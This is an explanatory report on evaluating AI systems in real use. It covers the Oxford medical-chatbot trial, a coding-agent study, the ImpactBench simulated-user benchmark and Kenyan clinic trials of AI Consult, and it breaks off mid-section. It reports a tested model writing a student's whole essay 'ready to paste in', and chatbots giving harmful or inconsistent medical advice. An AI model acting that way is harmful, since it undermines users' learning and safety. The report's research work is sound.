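# Evaluating AI systems in use: field evidence alongside model-level metrics

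## Three layers of evaluation: the model, its use and society

AI evaluation measures how well an AI system performs and what effects it has. In most evaluations, researchers give a model a set of inputs, score its outputs and publish the score. Such a score is a model-level metric, and it involves no real users or workplaces. To compare models, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. An answer earns a point only if it exactly matches the correct one, and researchers treat the total as a sign of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

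Outside the laboratory, a model is part of a deployed system, which also includes its interface, tools, permissions, users and workplace. Some deployed systems are agents, which use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. A field study is research on a system where people really use it, by experiment or by observation. Some of the evidence from field studies is qualitative, meaning descriptions rather than counts, such as an account of what a nurse did when the software's output conflicted with her judgment.

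An invented case shows why the difference between a model and a deployed system matters. A man has a sudden, violent headache, the worst of his life, and a stiff neck. He tells a chatbot only that his head hurts and that bright light bothers him, and it suggests a painkiller and a dark room. That advice is reasonable given what he wrote, but dangerous because he may be bleeding around the brain. A medical exam question would have included the sudden onset and the stiff neck, and the model might well have identified the haemorrhage. The exam therefore tests whether the model can reason from complete facts, but not whether a frightened patient will mention the key symptom, whether the chatbot will ask about it, or whether the patient will act on good advice. Omissions like his are common. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports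 that the opening message gave only partial information in 16 of 30 sampled conversations.

### The framework and its origin in system safety

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) sorted evaluations into three layers by what they examine. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, including training data and output filters. The human interaction layer covers whether the system does its job when people use it, for whom it works well, and how it affects its users, for example by encouraging over-reliance. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy, society and the natural environment.

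| Layer | Typical methods | What evaluators could learn about the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmarks, human rating of outputs, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) | Whether it names the haemorrhage when the prompt contains the full case |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of use | Whether patients mention the key symptom and follow the advice |
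| Systemic impact | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Whether patients across a region reach hospital sooner or later than before |

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. Evaluators at the capability layer can measure how often a model produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on the reader, the setting and whether the application clearly labels synthetic content. Whether public knowledge then suffers depends on factors such as norms of information sharing and whether fact-checking institutions exist. A model with a high error rate could therefore deceive nobody. Readers have little reason to check a model that is nearly always right, so its rare errors may spread further.

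Evaluators can work at all three layers at once, and a single method can serve more than one. Adversarial testing, for example, measures what a model can output, but a record of how hard the tester had to work is also evidence of how easily a malicious user would succeed. One layer cannot replace another, however. A harm too small for any affordable user experiment to detect may still be large across a whole population.

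The framework builds on system safety, a branch of engineering that took shape in the twentieth century as machines and the organisations around them grew more complex. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes the definition by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, as "the management of hazards", from their identification to their control. Older safety engineering listed the ways each component of a plant or machine could fail, and judged the whole from those checks. Weidinger and colleagues accept that this suited hazardous materials in confined industrial processes, but argue that it fails where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom.

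The reason is that an accident can occur even when every component meets its specification, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues in applying system safety to AI. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the connection between a car's brakes and its self-driving software as an example of an interaction that matters. The brakes may perform as specified and the software may run without a bug, yet the car will hit a wall if the software is designed for a shorter stopping distance than the brakes can deliver. Engineers therefore call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and cannot be determined from the parts alone. The same applies to the man with the headache, who typed nothing false and got a sensible reply to what he typed.

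The framework's central claim is therefore that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Capability still matters, because context cannot make up for a chatbot's failure to recognise a haemorrhage from a complete description. Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing critical, though insufficient.

Their division of labour is more open to dispute. They assign the capability layer mainly to model developers, the human interaction layer to application developers, and much of the systemic layer to governments and other outside parties. All the authors worked for a model developer, and the scheme leaves developers in charge of the layer they were already testing. They concede that one company often builds both the model and the product, and that application developers may hold usage data nobody else can see. Where both are true, the case for leaving the human interaction and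 systemic layers to outsiders is weak.

### What a score stands for

A benchmark can mislead when it fails to capture the concept it is named after. In measurement theory, such a concept is called a construct, for example mathematical reasoning or over-reliance, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures it. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and sets out their two checks. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together. Those scores should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else.

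Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result holds under conditions of real use. A licensing exam may be a fair measure of medical knowledge but have low ecological validity, because its scores may not predict what happens when a patient at home describes his own symptoms.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also give an example of how reusing questions from a respected source can introduce a flaw. The AIME, a school mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on a benchmark that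 reuses these questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with awkward numbers.

### How evaluations divide among the layers

For their 2023 paper, Weidinger and her co-authors collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October of that year. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% of these evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. In an extended version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and described three gaps.

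One gap, which they called the modality gap, was that most evaluations covered only text; four covered audio output and none covered video. There was also a risk gap, with little work on malicious use, threats to human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Even the well-studied areas were narrow. Of 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation. This is partly because benchmarks were reused. Winogender and WinoBias began as tests of whether a model can work out which person a pronoun refers to, but developers then adopted them as general measures of social bias. That was a failure of construct validity, and it spread through citation as researchers built tests for image models around the same pairing of gender and job.

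The context gap is the one that concerns field evidence. Few of the evaluations looked at people using a system, and fewer still at wider effects. This matters for more than coverage because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, evaluators without context can measure only the harms that somebody has already anticipated. An observer in a clinic can notice a failure that no benchmark writer thought to test for.

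These counts are biased in both directions. The search covered only English-language publications, and companies rarely publish their user testing, so the human interaction layer probably looks emptier than it was. But the review counted publications rather than use, so a benchmark that every laboratory runs each week counts the same as an interview study that one team carried out once.

The review is now out of date, particularly on audio and video. Two later surveys suggest that the context gap has persisted since, at least in research on agents. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) examined 84 papers on agent evaluation from January 2023 to April 2025. Technical metrics such as accuracy and speed appeared in 83% of them, and human-centred metrics such as trust and usability in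 30%. Only 15% had both, and 5% followed a system over time. The paper also gives the human-centred share as 34% for academic work and 57% for industry work. Both figures exceed the overall 30%, which is impossible if all three describe the same papers. The search terms also included "benchmark" and "metric", which would tend to pull in technical work. Still, neither problem seems large enough to overturn the finding that technical metrics are much more common than human-centred ones.

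The most recent count covers a field that ought to care about context more than most. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on agents for social good, in areas such as disaster response, public health and public administration. They sorted the papers by main type of evaluation:

| Type of evaluation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 |
| Simulation | 30 |
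| Offline benchmark | 12 |
| User study | 11 |
| Field study | 5 |
| Literature review or mixed | 18 |

User studies and field studies make up 16 of the 112 papers, or 14%. The two outer layers also had a combined share of 14% in the 2023 review, but the figures are not comparable because that review left out papers that contained no evaluation. Without the 36 conceptual studies, the share here rises to 21%. Benchmarks are not displacing fieldwork in this literature, since only 12 papers relied on one. Far more papers proposed a system without testing it, or tested it in a simulated world.

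Field studies are also uncommon among papers on the newer language-model agents. Nemkova and colleagues found some real-world deployment or small-scale test in 25% of the later papers and 28% of the earlier ones, a difference well within chance. Their labels are approximate. Two language models assigned most of them from titles and abstracts alone, and a human coder who checked 50 papers agreed with the better model on evaluation type 74% of the time. The team had weighted that sample towards papers on which the models disagreed, so agreement across the whole set is probably higher. The count also includes older multi-agent simulations that few people would now call agents. Any row could easily be off by several papers, but field studies would still be uncommon.

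### Why model-level metrics dominate

Model-level metrics have real advantages, which partly explain why they are so widely used. Weidinger and colleagues, who want more evaluation at the other two layers, describe most of these advantages. Once a benchmark exists, running it takes little more than computing time. A developer can run it repeatedly during training to see whether the latest change helped. The same test on the same model should give about the same result, so outsiders can check a published score, provided the company has not updated the model without announcing it. Models can also be ranked by their scores on the same test. Experiments with human participants are slower and more expensive, may expose participants to harm, and often rely on volunteers who do not resemble the eventual users.

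Timing may be the strongest argument for evaluating the model itself. A benchmark can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone outside the company has used the model, when stopping or retraining it is still fairly easy. Evidence of effects on society, by contrast, comes only after those effects have occurred. Weidinger and colleagues connect this with Collingridge's dilemma, which is that people can still change a technology early on, when they do not know what it will do, but by the time they know, it has become hard to change.

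Human-centred measures also lack common instruments. Among the agent papers that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed, 72% of technical metrics referred to a formal benchmark, while only 18% of human-centred metrics and 12% of economic ones used a validated instrument. Scores from a trust questionnaire that one team wrote for one hospital cannot be compared with scores from other questionnaires.

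These advantages come with what Weidinger and colleagues call a realism trade-off. Long observation in one workplace gives an accurate picture that may not apply to other workplaces, while an automated test can be used anywhere but captures little about any particular place. Frequent testing also runs into Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers who check a score every week will end up improving the score, whether or not what it is meant to measure improves.

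Commercial incentives push in the same direction. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 developers' release reports from 0 to 3 for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers control all seven, and evaluators can often assess them without knowing where or how people will use the model. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison favours outside evaluations, because a release report scored zero on every topic it left out, whereas Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of those topics. Their interviews with developers are more informative. One participant said that such evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us".

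Regulators like numbers they can check. Reuel and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised or independent body that a system meets stated requirements. It also encourages the use of repeatable tests, because a finding is easier to defend when a second assessor can rerun the test and get the same answer. An assessor can't do this with field evidence such as a hospital's first six months with a chatbot.

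## Experiments in which people use the model

In a controlled experiment, researchers recruit users, randomly assign them to different tools, give them all the same task, and score what they produce. The design keeps some of a benchmark's repeatability, because a second team can repeat the experiment with new participants. Because assignment is random, if the groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the likely cause.

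Research on health chatbots more often relies on self-reports. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 10 studies of symptom assessment and self-care, based mainly on what participants reported. The work on self-diagnosis largely measured whether people intended to follow a chatbot's advice, which may differ from what they would do.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

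The trial by Bean and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured what people decided. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate, and their combined lists became the answer key for those conditions. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

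The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three groups each used a chatbot running one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

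When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choice of action. About 43% of all choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

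The control group was significantly better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, so Bean and colleagues understate the difference when they summarise both results as no better than the control group. The control group's odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, although its success rate was under half. The course of action probably matters more for a patient's safety, and the chatbots made no measurable difference to how well people chose it.

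Some of the 60-point gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' score may come from models giving longer lists of conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it appeared on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had more chances to score, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Choice of action is a fairer comparison because models and participants each gave exactly one answer. The gap there was about 12 points on average, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. The scoring problem doesn't affect the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both groups answered under the same rules.

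### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched every conversation for the conditions the model mentioned. This separates cases where the model failed to suggest a condition from cases where it suggested one but the participant didn't use it.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
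|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, roughly 26 percentage points less than when they were given the full scenario. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models mentioned one. The drop from the models' suggestions to the participants' answers was therefore larger than the drop from full scenarios to conversation. Command R+ scored lowest on the full scenarios and highest in conversation, though its lead in conversation was small and could be due to chance.

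To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user began with only partial information. Seven of those users supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the model's possible answers.

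The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a British participant. Some users noticed errors and steered the conversation back, so the errors did not always lead to bad decisions.

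In the most widely reported example, two people given the brain haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) did not explain the difference but contrasted the phrases "worst headache ever" and "terrible" headache. Bean and colleagues present the pair as a case of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but note that only the person who got the right advice had said the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, so the example is partly about a missing symptom. Even so, a stiff neck and a terrible headache should have been enough to prompt a question about onset.

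Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a small rating exercise with a similar result. Five physicians gave clearly different ratings to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. This is only suggestive, because there were few raters and most of the laypeople were young and European. But if patients cannot tell a better answer from a worse one, satisfaction ratings will not reveal the problem either.

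### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues checked whether two testing methods that need no participants would have predicted the result. They started with MedQA, a widely used benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed. Their exam scores were higher than participants' accuracy in choosing an action in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than participants' accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

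Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so a developer could not have corrected for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score. The weak correlation may be partly noise, since the benchmark had only six relevant questions on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage. But exam questions also supply facts that a patient may leave out, which is a simpler reason to expect a poor match.

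The team then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructing it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulation therefore reproduced some of the drop in performance from the full scenario to the conversation, but the drop was much larger with people. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose wrongly, whereas ten people given the same scenario would notice and type different things.

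The simulation also did not show which scenarios would be hard. If simulated and human accuracy had risen together point for point, the line relating them would have had a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choice of action. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship. Each slope was estimated from only ten scenarios, with margins of error of up to 0.5, so the trial could have missed a moderate relationship. The result is strong evidence against this simulation and somewhat weaker evidence against simulation in general.

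### Whether the result holds for newer models

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, said the company had since phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

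Models have improved, and the 2024 percentages should not be applied to newer ones. But more accurate replies would address only part of the problem, because participants often failed to use correct suggestions. A newer model might help with that by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but this should be tested with people. Bean and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users.

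There is still little newer evidence. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026) argues that current models have the medical knowledge but lack the ability to reason safely with patients who leave things out, and it relies on the Oxford figures. The Oxford team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to Newsmax.

A much larger trial took place in China. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants, a completion date of July 2025, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology as sponsor. Participants used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. According to the trial listing on Syfrah, they made a guess before using their tool and updated it afterwards, a useful addition to the Oxford design because it lets researchers see whether the tool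 changed a right answer into a wrong one. The team also gave the same cases to 33 physicians and four AI models. The listings don't report how well the DeepSeek users did.

The type of user may matter as much as the age of the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge a list of diagnoses, and the Oxford participants struggled with both. Training cannot fully explain the difference, because Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models barely improved physicians' diagnoses. Still, the students' result shows that some people can benefit from the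 medical knowledge in these models.

### Coding agents and what their users understand

In the Oxford trial, people failed to get the right answer from a capable model. People who use a coding agent may get working software without understanding how it works. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students at two US colleges. The students had 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn.

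The researchers assigned half the students to an agent that edited their code directly and the other half to a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both ran on GPT-4.1, so the groups differed in how much of the code the AI wrote, not in the underlying model. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. They then had 20 minutes to add features to their games, this time all with the restricted chatbot.

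Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements. They did worse on three of the four types of question about their code.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names and identifiers that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick your own code from two equivalent versions | 59% | 96% |
| State the purpose of a piece of your code | 63% | 86% |
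| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

Averaged across the four question types, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The largest gap was in recognising their own code, which is partly a test of memory and favours people who typed it. The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably closer to what a programmer needs. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The 23-point gap in explaining what code was for is harder to attribute to memory, because those questions showed students the code.

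The two groups did about equally well at adding features, which is a more practical test. A statistical model suggests that agent users' scores rose by about 18 percentage points because they began with better code, but fell by about 20 because they understood it less well. This breakdown is less certain than the comparison between groups because the researchers assigned students to a tool, not to a level of understanding.

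Within the agent group, students who accepted the agent's edits without review averaged 62% on the questions, while those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The students who reviewed file by file also had stronger programming backgrounds, so review may not explain the whole difference. They still scored below the average chatbot user.

Neither a task-completion score nor a preference survey would show any of this. The agent did better on task completion, and the students preferred it even though they recognised that they understood less. But the study compared the agent with an unusually restrictive chatbot, designed to make students write code themselves, and GPT-4.1 was already dated in 2026. The study gives good evidence that delegating the writing of code reduces knowledge of it. It is harder to say how much that matters to someone who will always have an agent available,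 and one student asked what the point of learning was if the AI could build everything.

### Could simulated users replace people?

The main objection to experiments like these is that they are too slow. The Oxford results appeared about 16 months after the last participant finished, and by then the models tested were out of date. If a better test could replace the participants, developers could run it on every new model.

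One proposal is to write more realistic test questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the form of a test affects how often a model appears to misjudge the urgency of a case, which is a good reason to phrase prompts as patients would. However, the work involved no human participants, and more natural prompts cannot show whether anyone will follow the model's reply.

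Simulated users go further, because they can respond to what the model says. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test models on 809 metrics, each describing a behaviour that a model should show or avoid. For example, a model should encourage users to reason for themselves and should not claim to understand them better than their families do. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns.

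Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, with a hidden goal of provoking a failure. At set points it had to press harder or reveal something new. GPT-5.6 Luna then read each transcript and judged whether the behaviour being tested had occurred. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the models tested. In one conversation it first asked a student for ideas but later supplied an entire essay, "ready to paste in".

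To check the judge, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it assess the same 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict each time in 82.5% of them. A panel of 19 outside experts then rated a sample, and the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. That is a respectable 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But only four of the 809 metrics had several reviewers per conversation, so the comparison with a majority probably rests on about 36 conversations. On those metrics, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. When experts disagree that much, the meaning of a verdict can be in doubt even if the judge matches the majority.

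The choice of judge also creates a possible conflict of interest. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested, and it and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places for both desirable and harmful behaviour. Those results may be correct, but the ranking would be easier to trust if the judge came from a company with no model in the comparison.

Evaluators also need to check, separately from the judge, whether the simulated users behave like people. Ten of the project's own experts reviewed 86 conversations and rated the simulated user as somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them. These ratings show that the conversations look plausible, but not that the simulation predicts what real users would do. The Oxford team gave people and simulated patients the same scenarios, and the simulation predicted people's behavior poorly.

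The features that make ImpactBench fair for comparing models may also make it less realistic. Setting points for each conversation made repeated runs cover the same ground more consistently, but real users vary. They also often fail in undramatic ways, by forgetting a symptom or ignoring good advice, while a simulated user built to press a model until it misbehaves is suited to finding different problems. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against reading their failure rates as estimates of how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

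ImpactBench measures proxies, as its developers acknowledge. Passing a test of supporting independence does not show that a model makes anyone more independent, and six turns of conversation cannot reveal dependence or loss of skill over months. The developers leave the link between a model's behaviour and validated human outcomes to other research, and recommend pairing simulation with evidence from real users. ImpactBench can record that a model did a student's work, but research with people can also measure the effect on the student. In their coding experiment, Balepur and colleagues measured what students knew afterwards, and found a large loss on some questions and none on others.

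Simulation is useful for screening many models quickly and for testing situations too risky for volunteers, such as a suicidal crisis. The case for replacing human participants with simulated users is weak until the simulated users can predict human results on scenarios and models they were not tuned on. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial were crude by current standards, and newer ones may do better. Bean and colleagues have published the trial's conversations, which developers can use to build and test newer ones.

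### Limits of a short session with an invented problem

Participants in the Oxford trial were paid £2.25 to read clear descriptions of symptoms they did not have and decide what to type. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI research network at Stanford University, told CNA that people may behave differently when asking about their own health. It is hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. They can answer follow-up questions about where it hurts and have more reason to persist, but they may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues chose written cases to limit the risk to participants, and suggest testing models in more realistic conditions only after they succeed on the written cases.

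The choice of cases and participants also limits how far the results generalize. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search may work unusually well, and the courses of action were based on the British health system. All the participants spoke English and had signed up for online studies themselves. In the coding experiment, students built one small game for course credit, which is very different from maintaining a company's software.

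Both experiments were also short. A person who consults a chatbot every week may learn what to tell it, or may stop checking its answers, and neither change can appear in a single session. One experiment followed chatbot users' political views for eight weeks, but longer experiments cost more and participants may drop out.

Finally, the participants all worked alone. In practice, a patient might have a relative who insists on calling an ambulance, and a programmer usually has colleagues who review the code before release. Workplaces also have time pressure, existing software and managers who decide when staff must use the system. To find out whether an AI system helps under those conditions, researchers have to run the trial inside a working organisation, as one team did in Kenyan clinics.

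## Trials in working organisations

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which handle more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Penda's medical records software includes AI Consult, which uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. Researchers have examined the tool's advice, the decisions clinicians made with it and what happened to their patients, so readers can see how far a benefit at one stage carries through to the next.

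### How AI Consult works

In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. To assess this version's safety, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Despite the high agreement with guidelines, the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

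Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of each level of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
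- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed a low haemoglobin level and unusually small red cells, but whose clinician had diagnosed only tonsillitis. AI Consult flagged the untreated anaemia, and the clinician added it to the diagnosis.

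### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software generated alerts and stored them without showing them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The groups in the paper's own table add up to 39,579. The difference probably comes from two swapped digits in the size of the group with the tool, which the table gives as 20,589 visits and OpenAI as 20,859. Nothing important depends on it.)

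A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, the tests ordered, the diagnosis and the treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) in brackets. A negative number means more errors.

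| Type of error | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests ordered | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

The physicians applied a strict standard, and the published figures imply that they found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and a treatment error in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a group at the University of California, San Francisco that works on diagnosis, warns that the high baseline and the non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the reductions. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement. This is a lesser concern, because disagreement among raters who don't know which group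 a visit belongs to tends to hide a difference rather than create one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions as before but wrote down more of the answers would have scored better on history-taking. The treatment result is harder to explain this way, since the notes list the drugs the clinician prescribed. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, which made an independent trial more valuable.

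### What had to change before clinicians heeded the alerts

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last alert of any type was still red. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were leaving about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, however, and judged them generally sound.

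Some of the causes were technical. When many clinicians used the tool at once, replies arrived too late to be useful. Testing had not revealed this, and Penda's staff discovered it by sitting in with clinicians at every clinic. Engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds. Early alerts also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Before the green tick was added, clinicians would wait in case an alert was coming.

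The timing of the checks also mattered. Penda had first tried checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. They had to learn to write during the visit, which was a large change for them.

From March, Penda also trained people to use the alerts. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had helped, and managers told clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues credit this effort for the larger error reductions in the main period. Their evidence is suggestive, because the technical fixes and practice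 could also have helped, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. A better model cannot explain the change, because Penda used GPT-4o throughout.

Heeding the alerts lengthened visits, from a median of 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it. Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

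### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. It was a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients at once. Each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients, because an officer could not be expected to forget the tool's advice between patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without.

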